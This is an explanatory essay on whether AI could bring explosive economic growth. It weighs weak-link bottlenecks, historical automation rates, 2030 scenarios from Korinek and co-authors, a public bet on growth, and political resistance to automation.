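Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward. Making everyone richer requires improving nearly every link, but an attacker only has to break one. AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before AI could do most jobs.

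### Fitting weak links to the past

Real economies are more flexible than the chair workshop, because customers and companies can often make do with less of one thing and more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, every task is needed in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, no task is essential, and unlimited output from a few of them would be enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

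output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's spending that goes to those tasks.

| What machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All office and other cognitive work, one-third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nine-tenths of the economy | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

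Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a 19 percent gain from perfect automation of cognitive work. That number is misleadingly small, though economists often quote it as a sign of how little AI could do. It is closer to a first-year effect than a final one, because it assumes that nothing else changes and the displaced workers do no other work. (In the chair workshop, nine of the ten workers would sit idle and free machines would add nothing.) If all the displaced office workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same equations would give a gain of 48 percent. If investors then doubled the stock of machines and buildings too, output would be about 2.4 times as large.

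The rest of the paper estimates how fast automation has happened. Nobody kept records of which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic." Based on its answers, American private businesses automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining manual tasks each year. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Most of the gain from automation came from moving tasks to machines that kept improving. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

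These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If it overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimates have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti gave a talk six weeks before the draft with the 87 percent figure. Balsinde's (2026) summary of that talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that automation accounted for around half of past growth.

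They then project the model forward, letting machines automate research as well as production. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, and in the other, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
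| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do everything | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

Jones and Tonetti consider the two columns extremes, so neither is a forecast. The second starts with growth about twice as fast as America's has been, so its dates are probably too early even if the rest is right. The first is less reassuring than it looks, because its distant future depends on a very small difference. In an intermediate case, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year. If the feedback between ideas and automation were 5 percent weaker, growth would settle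 at about 9 percent, and if it were slightly more than 5 percent stronger, growth would explode. The model does show fairly convincingly that feedback this close to the threshold takes generations to have much effect.

### Would we see it coming?

If the weak links were about to disappear, national statistics might show signs of it. In a 2015 paper that Aghion and his co-authors cite, the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests for whether an economic singularity was approaching. If information technology could easily replace everything else, productivity growth should be accelerating, and capital's share of income and information technology's share of the economy should both be rising. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

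One of these signs has since become stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income was about the same in 2000 as in 1950 but rose from 33 to 42 percent between 2000 and 2023. But growth has not accelerated, and a higher capital share can also come from companies charging more than they used to.

The capital share may not be a good warning sign of a growth explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's intermediate case, it stays between 36 and 37 percent even when machines improve as fast as computers have and growth explodes. In their slower version, the futures with and without an explosion look the same for the next 75 years.

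In the chair workshop, a more direct measure is the share of the remaining manual work that machines take over each year. For the workshop to grow by 15 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 13 percent of that work annually. That is almost eight times the pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the American economy since 1950.

### Removing the last link

Once a machine can do the tenth task, the workshop no longer needs workers, and it can sell chairs to buy more machines. Jones and Tonetti accept this. The disagreement is about whether and when machines will do everything that matters. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to their different views of weak links.

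Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the historical trend was slow because each machine did one job, whereas AI systems can now apply what they learn to many. Its author expects robots to match ordinary workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Some weak links, such as energy, would remain, but human labour would no longer be one of them.

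Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, including calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will soon outperform people at any of these jobs that growth requires. This is a fair point about dementia care and kindergarten teaching, because a company could keep building factories and robots even if machines never learned to do either.

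But economic output consists of what people pay for, and they may want to pay for human work. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn over $17 an hour, several times the average wage in India. If rich people spent most of their extra income on care, teaching and coffee from other humans, measured growth would be slow however many robots there were. If they mostly reinvested that income in more machines, growth would be fast.

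Growth could also become very fast long before automation is complete. In Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, a simulation that includes bottlenecks gives growth above 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's result, because weak links limit how much the economy gains in total, while its growth rate along the way depends on how fast tasks are automated. For example, a chair workshop that automates 30 percent of its tasks makes 43 percent more chairs. Its output grows by 20 percent a year if the automation takes two years, but by less than 2 percent a year if it takes twenty.

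### From steam engines to chatbots

Earlier technologies spread slowly. Crafts estimates that steam contributed little to British productivity growth before 1830, and that its largest contribution came about a century after James Watt's improved engine of 1769. Early engines used so much coal that they paid off mainly where coal was cheap, and mill owners kept using water wheels. Steam became much more useful after 1850, when engineers adopted high-pressure engines that needed less fuel for the same work.

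Electricity took decades too. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but American factories needed new layouts before they could make full use of electric motors. The Foundation for American Innovation cites work by Thomas Philippon, who looked for dates when productivity began to rise by larger yearly amounts. He found only one in 130 years of American data, around 1930. In British income per person, he found one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830.

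These delays matter less if a technology keeps raising growth once it has spread. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth while people were installing them, and the effect faded once everyone had them. Dynamos led to many further inventions, and microscopes made scientists better at discovery, so both had longer-lasting effects. If AI is like the light bulb, fast adoption would produce a short boom.

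AI is spreading faster than steam did, partly because companies can use it over the internet on computers they already own. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a conversation between two of the group's researchers, describes AI's spread as extraordinarily fast, without the roadblocks people had expected.

Companies can adopt a technology quickly and still use it for little of their work. According to Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 18 percent of American companies used AI in late 2025, and these companies employed 32 percent of workers. Most used it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. They estimate that in mid-2026 people made significant use of AI in about 14 percent of work tasks, and that they did about a tenth of the work in those tasks with its help, or roughly 1.4 percent of all work. They consider the 14 percent conservative because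 it comes from 2025 data and leaves out tasks for which people rarely used AI. Even if the true figure were three times as high, most of the economy would still be working much as it did before.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but they think double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. They recommend thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which is why they call 4 to 5 percent "already massive." At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

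They accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But in their view such models make five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, and not on messy jobs, human contact or goods that depend on scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
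4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The outcome requires all five, but they are not independent. AI good enough to automate research would probably also be good enough to automate a great deal of other work. Multiplying their separate chances would therefore probably understate the chance that all five hold. If each had a 70 percent chance, for example, multiplying would give only about 17 percent.

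Moll and Imas's fifth assumption may not be necessary, at least for a few years of double-digit growth. In Korinek and his co-authors' most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent, almost all of it from automating existing work, while AI raises the stock of ideas by less than 1 percent. The first two assumptions are much harder to do without, because they are another way of describing weak links.

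Moll has also bet on his view, on terms reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). If American output per person grows by 15 percent or more in any year up to the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Otherwise, MacAskill's side loses $60,000.

At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if their chance of winning is above 20 percent. They should want a higher chance, though, because if they win, everyone will be much richer and the money will matter less to them. The bet can't settle whether growth will be explosive by the usual definition, since 15 percent is half of the 30 percent threshold.

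Most forecasters are more cautious than either side. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected American growth to reach about 2.5 percent a year by 2030, compared with a standard forecast of 2 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of the economists surveyed doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it.

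### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and his co-authors wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. They set out three scenarios that start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and they give no probabilities for them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
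| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The scenarios differ so much because their assumptions multiply. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as much work as in the modest one and is used for three times as large a share of that work, so it takes part in 7.5 times as much work overall. AI is also far more productive in the extreme scenario. Reaching that scenario would require the share of work done with AI to rise from about 1.4 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years.

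Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti, in which AI that is infinitely productive at all cognitive work adds only 19 percent to output. In this paper, AI does about half of cognitive work, a little over twice as well as before, and adds 32 percent. The gain is larger mainly because displaced workers can find other jobs, the stock of machines grows by 56 percent, and the elasticity is 0.5 instead of 0.3. None of these choices is unreasonable, so economists who agree that weak links matter can still disagree about whether the effect of AI will be modest or enormous.

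The gain in output depends heavily on the supply of machines. The extreme scenario adds 32 percent to output, but this falls to 21 percent if investors and chip makers respond to higher returns only a third as strongly as the scenarios assume. The gain rises to 43 percent if the economy can add machines without any rise in their cost.

The extreme growth rate also might not last, because it occurs while AI is taking over a large block of office work. The scenarios stop at 2030 and leave out rapid progress in robotics, so they don't show whether growth would then fall back, as it does in the light-bulb case, or whether robots would start to take over the next block of work. They also leave out some ways better research could speed up automation, so the small contribution from new ideas is probably an underestimate.

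Slow growth today is weak evidence against the extreme scenario, because almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The share of work done with AI should show which path the economy is on much sooner than growth will.

### Who could refuse the machines?

People's choices can also be weak links. Conversable Economist lists political and organisational change among the possible limits on growth, and a permit that takes five years can delay a power station as much as a shortage of turbines.

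Workers tried to stop machines during the Industrial Revolution. Between 1811 and 1816, groups calling themselves Luddites broke stocking frames and looms in the Midlands and the north of England, and in 1830 farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines. Hardly any of the people whose work was disappearing could vote. The government sent soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In 1814 it repealed a law that required seven years of apprenticeship in many trades. Guilds and craftsmen had used that law to keep outsiders away.

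In the extreme scenario, 18 percent of cognitive workers, including managers, teachers, lawyers and office staff, are unemployed by 2030, and those who keep their jobs earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI. These workers are much better placed to influence governments than weavers were. The faster AI raises growth by replacing people, the stronger the pressure to slow it down is likely to be. Korinek and his co-authors leave politics out of their model, so their extreme scenario assumes that nobody acts on that pressure.

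Governments could reduce the pressure by sharing the gains. By the paper's estimate, transfers worth about 9 percent of output would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. But no country has paid compensation on that scale for technological change.

In early modern Europe, competition between states weakened attempts to hold technology back. If a town's guild banned a machine, merchants could buy from places that allowed it, and smugglers defeated England's ban on exporting machinery. Rivalry could also weaken attempts to restrict AI research now, especially because software crosses borders more easily than spinning machines did.

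Competition between countries has less effect on work that people have to buy locally. A country that requires human doctors to sign prescriptions, or human teachers to run classrooms, won't lose many patients or pupils to its neighbours. Governments also sometimes give up a productive technology despite foreign competition. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France kept dozens running. Competition is least likely to remove rules about medicine, schools and building, which cover much of the work that is already hardest to automate.

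Advanced AI also depends on chips that smugglers would struggle to copy. A skilled mechanic could rebuild an English spinning machine from memory, but only a few factories in the world can make the best chips. If the countries that control those factories agreed to limit AI, they could enforce those limits far more effectively than England enforced its export ban.
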